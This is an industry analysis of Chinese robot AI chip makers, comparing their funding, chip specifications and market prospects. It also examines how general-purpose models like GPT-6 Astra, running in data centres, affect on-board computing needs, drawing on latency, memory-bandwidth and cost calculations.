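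Houmo recently closed a Series B of several billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *存算一体AI芯片企业后摩智能完成数十亿元B轮融资* (2026), which cites people familiar with the deal. That round alone may exceed Huixi's total fundraising for the year. The money will pay for M50 deliveries and two more generations of chips.

### Xilect

Xilect has no chip yet. The graphics-chip designer MetaX and the humanoid robot maker UBTech set it up in 2026 with registered capital of RMB 100 million, each taking a 35.01% stake. MetaX's founder, Chen Weiliang, is chairman and UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, is vice-chairman, according to 江夏's *优必选与沐曦联手造芯，人形机器人“国产大脑”时代开启？* (2026). In November Xilect announced an RMB 500 million angel round.

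Xilect's SoC is meant to combine perception, decision-making and motion control, and to outperform Nvidia's Thor in every respect. Yicai reported that in June the founders planned to send the finished design to a foundry in the second half of 2027 and start mass production in 2028. According to TechNode's *MetaX and UBTech-backed robotics chip startup Xilect raises RMB 500 million* (2026), partners will get a development platform in 2027 and the first chip will follow in 2028. The two timetables are consistent if the development platform uses existing chips or very early samples.

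By 2028 Thor will be about three years old. Beating it might still be enough in China if US export rules keep its successor out. But the rules that restrict Huixi's choice of foundry also apply to Xilect.

The table compares the five companies and marks which entries are plans. Press coverage also names the car-chip designer Black Sesame as a contender, but gives no robot customer or sales figure to compare.

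| Company | Product | Advertised peak | Robot makers using it | Money raised | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huixi | R1 MAX | 500 TOPS, INT8 | AgiBot, Leju | Over RMB 2.5bn in 2026 | Volume deliveries since October 2025 |
| D-Robotics | S600 | 560 TOPS, INT8 | Over 20 adopters by its own count, some not yet shipping | USD 770m since May 2025 | Launched November 2025 |
| Rockchip | RK3588 with RK1828 | 20 TOPS for the RK1828 | Unitree and Deep Robotics (RK3588 only) | Listed in Shanghai | Pair demonstrated September 2026 |
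| Houmo | M50 | 160 TOPS, INT8 | None named | Several billion yuan in Series B | Volume production, mainly for other devices |
| Xilect | Unnamed SoC | Above Thor (plan) | None | RMB 500m | Test platform 2027, chip 2028 (plans) |

### Three years for a chip, half a year for a model

The companies disagree about whether anyone should design a chip for robots alone. Su thinks it is too risky because a chip may take three years to develop, while the favoured design of robot models can change in six months. A chip built around one approach may therefore be outdated by the time it is ready. Houmo's chief executive, Wu Qiang, told Zhao that the company won't make a chip that only robots can use because the robot market "has not taken off" in volume.

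Xilect argues that general chips fit robots badly because they were designed for servers or phones. A robot needs quick responses, low power use and exact control of dozens of joints at once. According to RFID世界网's *沐曦优必选5亿造机器人大脑* (2026), Xilect intends to design its chip around what UBTech's robots run. Huixi has not said whether its next chip will be for robots only, but robots are the only market in which it has known volume sales, so in practice it is making a similar bet.

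Everyone here recommends the strategy that suits their own company. Su's employer sells car chips, Houmo sells servers, and one of Xilect's founding shareholders is a robot maker.

Su's argument is strongest against circuits built for one kind of network. The R1 supports him here, since its programmable accelerator let it run models that came out after it was designed. But many of a robot's needs change much more slowly than its models. Whatever network becomes popular next year, the chip will still have to load weights quickly for a single robot, read several cameras, and send commands to the joints on time. A company can design for those needs and leave the rest programmable. D-Robotics already does some of this with the S100, which has a small real-time controller on the same chip as the AI accelerator.

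Xilect's timetable also weakens the objection a little. If it finishes the design in late 2027, it can still respond to changes in models until some time before then. After that, it can change nothing for perhaps a year, though it has to make the most expensive decisions, such as how much memory bandwidth to provide, early in the design.

### Counting the robots

Checking Wu's objection requires market figures, but good ones are scarce. A market study by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, in a chip designer's draft prospectus for Hong Kong (2026), puts China's market for "embodied AI" computing chips at RMB 131.5 billion in 2026. That figure is of almost no use for robots, because the study also counts cars, industrial equipment, and even data centres and telephone base stations. If Chinese companies built 100,000 robots a year with a RMB 10,000 computer in each, the computers would total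 RMB 1 billion, less than 1% of the study's figure.

Robot makers' own production figures are more helpful:

- AgiBot had built 15,000 robots by June 2026, the last 10,000 of them in under seven months.
- Genisom had also built more than 15,000 by June, according to 财经网's *智身科技完成数亿元人民币B轮融资* (2026).
- UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, for about RMB 760,000 each on average.

Some large makers are missing from this list, and many of the robots on it are too simple to need 500 TOPS. Still, the figures suggest a market of tens of thousands of robots a year, compared with the roughly 2 million chips D-Robotics ships annually.

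If a new chip and its software cost RMB 1 billion to develop, and each chip sells for RMB 5,000 more than it costs to make, the company must sell 200,000 chips to recover its money. AgiBot and Genisom had built about 30,000 robots between them by June. To break even by supplying all of those robots, the company would have needed to earn RMB 33,000 on each, about the full price of a Thor module.

On present volumes, then, Wu is right. But a chip begun today will go on sale around 2029, so its designers have to bet on that year's volumes. AgiBot has recently been building robots at a rate of at least 17,000 a year. If that doubled every year, it would build about 137,000 in 2029, and a year and a half at that rate would cover the RMB 1 billion. Three doublings are possible for an industry this young, but no supplier should count on them, or on winning all of AgiBot's orders.

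Growth would probably also push prices down. In 中国经济周刊's *人形机器人进产线 芯片成“必争之地”* (2026), D-Robotics' chief executive, Wang Cong, said he expects the chip to settle at 5 to 10% of a robot's cost, as in phones and cars. That would be RMB 5,000 to 10,000 in a robot that costs RMB 100,000 to build. A supplier that clears RMB 2,500 on each chip would need to sell 400,000, twice as many as before. Foreign chips currently make up about a third of a robot's cost, so suppliers can still charge much more than Wang's range.

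A general-purpose chip avoids this problem only if customers outside robotics also buy it. Houmo can sell the M50 for servers, and Horizon can spread the cost of a shared design over cars. Huixi meant to sell the R1 for cars too, but didn't win that market. Unless it finds a second market, Huixi has to recover the whole cost of its next chip from robots, however general the design. This puts it at a disadvantage to D-Robotics that a faster chip would not remove.

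### When a robot maker owns its chip supplier

D-Robotics lists UBTech as an S600 customer, but UBTech also owns part of Xilect, which will compete with D-Robotics. UBTech can buy the S600 until Xilect has a chip to sell, and use the prospect of that chip to bargain for a lower price.

UBTech can't support a chip company by itself. Even if Xilect's chips cost nothing to make and UBTech saved the full RMB 34,000 price of a Thor on every robot, recovering the RMB 500 million angel round would take 14,700 robots, or almost 14 years of sales at UBTech's 2025 rate. Xilect therefore has to sell to other robot makers, most of which compete with UBTech.

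Xilect's ties to UBTech could deter rival robot makers such as AgiBot. A chip supplier learns early how many robots a customer plans to build and what they will be able to do, and AgiBot may not want to share that with a company whose vice-chairman runs UBTech. MetaX's equal stake and the new investors make Xilect more independent than a UBTech subsidiary would be, but UBTech's rivals would have less reason to worry about sharing their plans with an outside supplier such as Huixi. AgiBot's stake in Huixi is too small to cause the same problem.

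AgiBot designing its own chip would be a much more serious threat to Huixi. This was rumoured in July, and AgiBot did not confirm it when 上海证券报 asked. If the design cost RMB 1 billion and AgiBot made 17,000 robots a year, spreading that cost over three years of production, or about 51,000 robots, would add roughly RMB 20,000 to each one before manufacturing. That is a poor deal if AgiBot can buy a suitable computer for RMB 10,000, but the design cost per robot would halve each time output doubled. Huixi needs AgiBot to grow, but past a certain size AgiBot will have good reason to design its own chip. Large carmakers were already big enough to do this when Huixi tried to sell them the R1.

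AgiBot also has other Chinese suppliers. In July its senior vice-president Wang Chuang told Yicai, in *钢铁独角兽，试装中国芯* (2026), that the company was pursuing "preliminary cooperation" with more than one domestic computing company, but gave no names. Huixi says its volume deliveries to AgiBot had begun nine months earlier, which fits poorly with "preliminary". Perhaps Wang was talking about other suppliers, or the R1 was still in only a small share of AgiBot's robots.

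Phones offer a more hopeful precedent for independent suppliers. Apple and Huawei design their own processors, but most other brands still buy from Qualcomm or MediaTek because few companies sell enough phones to justify designing their own chip. Wang Cong expects independents to keep an edge in robots through larger purchasing volumes, accumulated software, and what their engineers learn during the two or three months it takes to get a customer's robot working. Wang runs an independent supplier himself, but his last point is credible because TARS said it wanted a chip supplier to provide both more computing power and a team with the experience to help debug the robot.

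These advantages favour whichever independent chipmaker wins customers first. Frost & Sullivan notes that customers find it hard to change chips. That should help Huixi keep Leju, but will also make it harder for Huixi to win companies that have built their robots around the S600.

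## General-purpose AI models and the need for computing on board

Robot makers buy chips like the R1 because they expect the AI model to run on the robot. In September 2026, a model running in a data centre proved surprisingly good at controlling robot arms, and the industry began to ask how much computing a robot needs on board.

### GPT-6 Astra on a robot arm

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that writes, programs and operates computers. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. The painting was remarkably good after five rounds, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

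Astra controls a robot arm in a simple loop. It receives camera pictures, reasons about the next step and gives a target position for the gripper. A conventional program then works out the joint angles (机器之心, *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*, 2026), and the loop repeats with new pictures. Nobody had trained Astra for the arm, though its general training data may well have included footage of robots.

Tests by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, added to the alarm. Astra succeeded more often than some fine-tuned vision-language models and "world action models". World action models predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do. 赵 reports this comparison without the tasks, success rates or times, so "some" could mean most of the fine-tuned models or only the weakest few.

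*智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (周, 2026) names the winners of BAAI's first official rankings, published on 24 November, but gives no score for Astra. In simulation, ten models attempted 98 tasks and π0.5 won with 59.83 points. On real robots, ten models attempted 50 tasks, about ten times each, and InternVLA-A1.5 won with 66.56. Both winners are specialised robot models, so if Astra was included, it did not come first in either ranking. An earlier BAAI test of 12 open robot models suggests that some of them aren't very hard to beat. The best managed only 16.7% on complex combinations of tasks, according to 虎嗅's *世界模型爆火，GPT-6把手伸向机器人* (2026).

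邓 (2026) reports in *CoRL 2026 青年最高荣誉唯一华人得主清华赵行* that Nvidia researchers measured success rates of 66% for Astra and 28% for π0.5 on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks. On RoboDojo, Astra scored 22 points and π0.5 scored 7. That benchmark includes precise insertion and eight tasks with instructions that the models have not seen in training (*RoboDojo*, 2026), so only parts of it suit a model with broad general knowledge.

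Astra was much weaker at precise work. On a real robot arm, it put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The difference, about 94 versus 198 successes out of 480, is far too large to be chance. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

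General-purpose AI models could reduce demand for powerful robot chips. If the model runs in a data centre, the robot only has to send pictures, receive targets and control its motors. A cheap chip such as Rockchip's RK3588 can do that, and 500 TOPS would be wasted. 数智前线 reports in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) that investors in robot-model companies now ask whether general models will replace those companies.

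### Planning, action and motor control

Engineers usually divide a robot's control into three layers. System 2 interprets the goal and plans the steps, System 1 turns each step into movements, and System 0 controls the motors. A VLA mostly does the work of System 1. The boundaries are loose, and BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, says experts often disagree about which layer an ability belongs to.

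Zhao Xing, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the robot start-up Galaxea AI, would divide a robot's computing by speed. If an object slips in a robot's hand, the robot may have to react within about 20 milliseconds. Some planning within a task takes about 200 milliseconds, and planning a whole task can take several seconds.

In a keynote at the robotics conference CoRL, Zhao also said that System 0 updates hundreds of times a second, System 1 tens of times a second, and System 2 once every few seconds or minutes. These rates are compatible with the reaction times, because a robot needs several updates to notice a change and correct for it. For example, six updates take 20 ms at 300 a second and 200 ms at 30 a second.

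Different jobs need different layers. In Zhao's view, fixed and repetitive assembly needs only System 0, while parcel sorting needs a strong System 1 because every parcel is different. A restaurant robot needs some of each. Housework needs a strong System 2, but the robot does not have to work quickly.

Astra adds mostly to System 2. General-purpose models took the top three places in BAAI's test of "embodied reasoning", which uses questions about physical scenes instead of a moving robot. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 75 points, while RynnBrain 1.1, a robot model, came 18th with 49.5.

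### How long it takes to read the weights

Memory bandwidth sets a lower limit on how fast each layer's model can run. A model with 4 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 4 GB of weights. Nvidia's specifications give Thor a bandwidth of 273 GB/s, so one pass through the model takes at least

4 GB ÷ 273 GB/s = 0.0147 seconds, or about 15 ms.

A model with 100 billion parameters takes 25 times as long.

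| | 4 billion parameters (4 GB) | 100 billion parameters (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Thor T5000, 273 GB/s | 15 ms | 366 ms |
| R1 MAX, about 200 GB/s | 20 ms | 500 ms, if its memory can hold the model |

Neither chip can run the 4-billion-parameter model fast enough for a robot to catch a slipping object, which requires a reaction within 20 ms. Reading the model's weights would take all of that time on the R1 and leave only 5 ms on Thor for the cameras, the arithmetic and the motors. Reflexes this fast need a much smaller network or a conventional program. For a reaction within 200 ms, the 4-billion-parameter model leaves plenty of time, but the 100-billion-parameter model is too slow on both chips.

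The large model looks too slow for planning. Several seconds are available, enough for one pass, but a language model makes a full pass for each token of its plan. A 50-token plan would take at least 18 seconds on Thor and 25 on the R1, while the 4-billion-parameter model could generate it in about a second on either.

Thor's 128 GB of memory could hold a 100-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, although Wang He, the founder of the robot maker Galbot, told a BAAI event that even a model of that size cannot run on a robot at all today. The obstacle is speed, and designers have ways around it. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. If a 100-billion-parameter model used 10 billion, Thor could write the 50-token plan in just under two seconds, but all the weights would still have to be in memory.

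These are minimum times, and real models take longer. The table below lists measured times for one pass, along with the slowest reaction time, which is twice as long. Xu and colleagues measured the times on Thor, and Huixi's engineers measured those on the R1 and Orin.

| Model and computer | One pass | Slowest reaction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on Thor, optimised | 44 ms | 88 ms |
| Zhao's 16-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090D | 60 ms | 120 ms |
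| RhinoVLA on the R1 | 86 ms | 171 ms |
| π0.5 on Thor, before optimisation | 318 ms | 636 ms |
| π0.5 on Orin, standard software | 858 ms | 1.7 s |
| Slowest of 18 open VLAs on Thor | 6.3 s | 12.6 s |

RhinoVLA on the R1 meets the 200 ms target with 29 ms to spare. The R1 is therefore fast enough for System 1, but only with a small, carefully tuned model. None of the combinations comes near 20 ms.

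The RTX 5090D is a desktop graphics card, and a robot chip wouldn't match Zhao's result. If the card has the same 1,792 GB/s bandwidth as the ordinary 5090, and bandwidth alone determined the speed, the 60 ms would become about 390 ms on Thor and 540 ms on the R1. A robot that needs a model of that size would need a much better memory system than either chip has.

### Eighteen seconds per call

Most of the benchmarks Astra did well on have no time limit. In the Nvidia researchers' test, each call to the model took about 18 seconds and the robot spent 97% of its time waiting, so it moved for only about half a second after each call.

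Zhao tested what happens with a clock running. He gave a simulated robot five household tasks in five kitchens it had never seen, with 50 seconds for each task, and connected a leading general model in five ways. The model could:

- write a program in advance that the robot then ran alone
- write a program and help if it failed
- choose among ready-made skills, with about four calls per task
- control the robot directly
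- control it directly and also use software tools for calculations.

Without a time limit, the program written in advance succeeded 45% of the time, and each of the others succeeded more than 60% of the time. With a time limit, the success rate fell to 15% for direct control and 20% for direct control with tools.

Zhao concludes that a slow model works well as long as small, fast networks carry out the movements. This is plausible, but 邓 doesn't give the timed success rate for the version with ready-made skills, which would prove it. Four calls at 18 seconds each would take 72 seconds, so in that version either the calls must have been faster or the robot kept moving during them.

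The delay would rule out direct control in many factories. A loading station at one BMW plant has a 37-second cycle, 数智前线 reports, which is enough time for Astra to make one decision and most of another. Walking is even harder. When someone had Astra directly control a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

Complicated tasks can take far longer. On the simulation platform RoboColiseum, tasks that tested how well a model follows instructions averaged 32.5 minutes and 16.7 decisions, or nearly two minutes per decision, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four general models, including Astra, did worse than a specialised robot model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

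The cost of tokens is another problem. In one test, Astra spent four hours and USD 55 putting a pen into a pen holder. At that rate, renting the model would cost more than a Thor T5000 after 364 hours, or 33 shifts of 11 hours.

Using the model only as a planner is much cheaper. 数智前线 puts the time per call at 18.56 seconds. If such calls took up nearly all of those four hours, each cost about 7 cents, and a four-call task would cost about 28 cents. That is too much for sorting a parcel but might be acceptable for tidying a room.

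Networks also add delay. A signal in optical fibre needs at least 10 ms to travel to a data centre 1,000 km away and back, which is half the time available for catching a slipping object. Factories worry more about interruptions than about the average delay. Wang Zhongyuan told 界面新闻 (2026), in *对话智源研究院王仲远*, that one network fault could make a production-line robot malfunction and cost tens of millions of yuan. A robot with its own System 1 could finish the current movement or stop safely, whereas one that depends on a data centre for every movement might have to stop with a tablet half inside a test machine.

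A Chinese robot maker that relied on Astra would also depend on an American supplier, as it does with Thor. It could instead use a Chinese planner such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and which came fifth in BAAI's reasoning test with 65.8 points.

Several of the people making these objections stand to gain from them. Zhao's company sells robot models, and BAAI helped start Galbot, which also owns shares in Huixi. Wang He therefore has two reasons to want more computing on robots. But anyone with access to Astra can repeat the delay measurements, and by late November Wang Zhongyuan knew of no production line that used the model.

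### Which chip would benefit

Robot companies are mostly combining general models with their own. X Square and EngineAI have built software around Astra, which they call a harness, to decide which robot skill to use next and whether to continue, according to 第一财经's *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (2026). Astra can also check a VLA's proposed movements before the robot makes them. In one test, this raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining. The percentages fit 7 and 31 successes in 120 attempts, so the improvement is probably real, but the robot still failed about three times out of four.

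A chip of the R1's class would do well if this arrangement lasts and the VLA on the robot stays at roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Parcel sorting is a good example, because the robot has to adjust to each parcel quickly but rarely needs a new plan. The general model would then help Huixi, since a better planner lets the same robot do more jobs, which may increase robot sales.

Su Zhizhong of Horizon Robotics expects that System 1 may shrink, because general models are taking over more of the understanding. A smaller chip would then be enough. A 1-billion-parameter model would fit easily even on Rockchip's 20-TOPS co-processor.

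Robots doing fixed factory work, such as on the tablet line in Nanchang, could also use a smaller chip, since Zhao classifies this work as hardly needing a large model on board.

Zhang Quanlu of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence suggests that factories could also run the models for several robots on one server in the building, while a chip on each robot handles real-time control. The factory would then need neither a distant data centre nor an expensive computer in every robot. If each robot needed a new set of movements every half second, one RTX 5090D running Zhao's model at 60 ms a pass could serve eight robots, the whole row at Nanchang. A fault in the server or the local network would stop all eight at once, so the factory would need a spare. A shared server is probably a more immediate threat to Huixi than Astra is, because it works with existing models and hardware and is aimed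 at the customers most likely to buy robots in large numbers.

Larger chips would have an advantage if robots have to plan without a reliable connection, for example in homes or outdoors, or if System 1 grows towards the 16 billion parameters of Zhao's model. There is a precedent in cars, where a system Zhao helped to develop runs a slow vision-language model and fast driving software in the same vehicle. More than 400,000 cars now use it. A robot version would need enough memory for both models and enough bandwidth to keep the slow one from delaying the fast one. The R1 has little bandwidth to spare, so Huixi would have to rely on its next chip for this.

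That chip will have to compete with the general models available in about 2029. Astra's 18.56-second call would have to become 93 times faster to allow a reaction within 200 ms, not counting network delay. If the time halved every six months, it would reach 200 ms in a little over three years, around the end of 2029. Nobody has shown that it will fall that fast, but XDOF's results doubled in two months.
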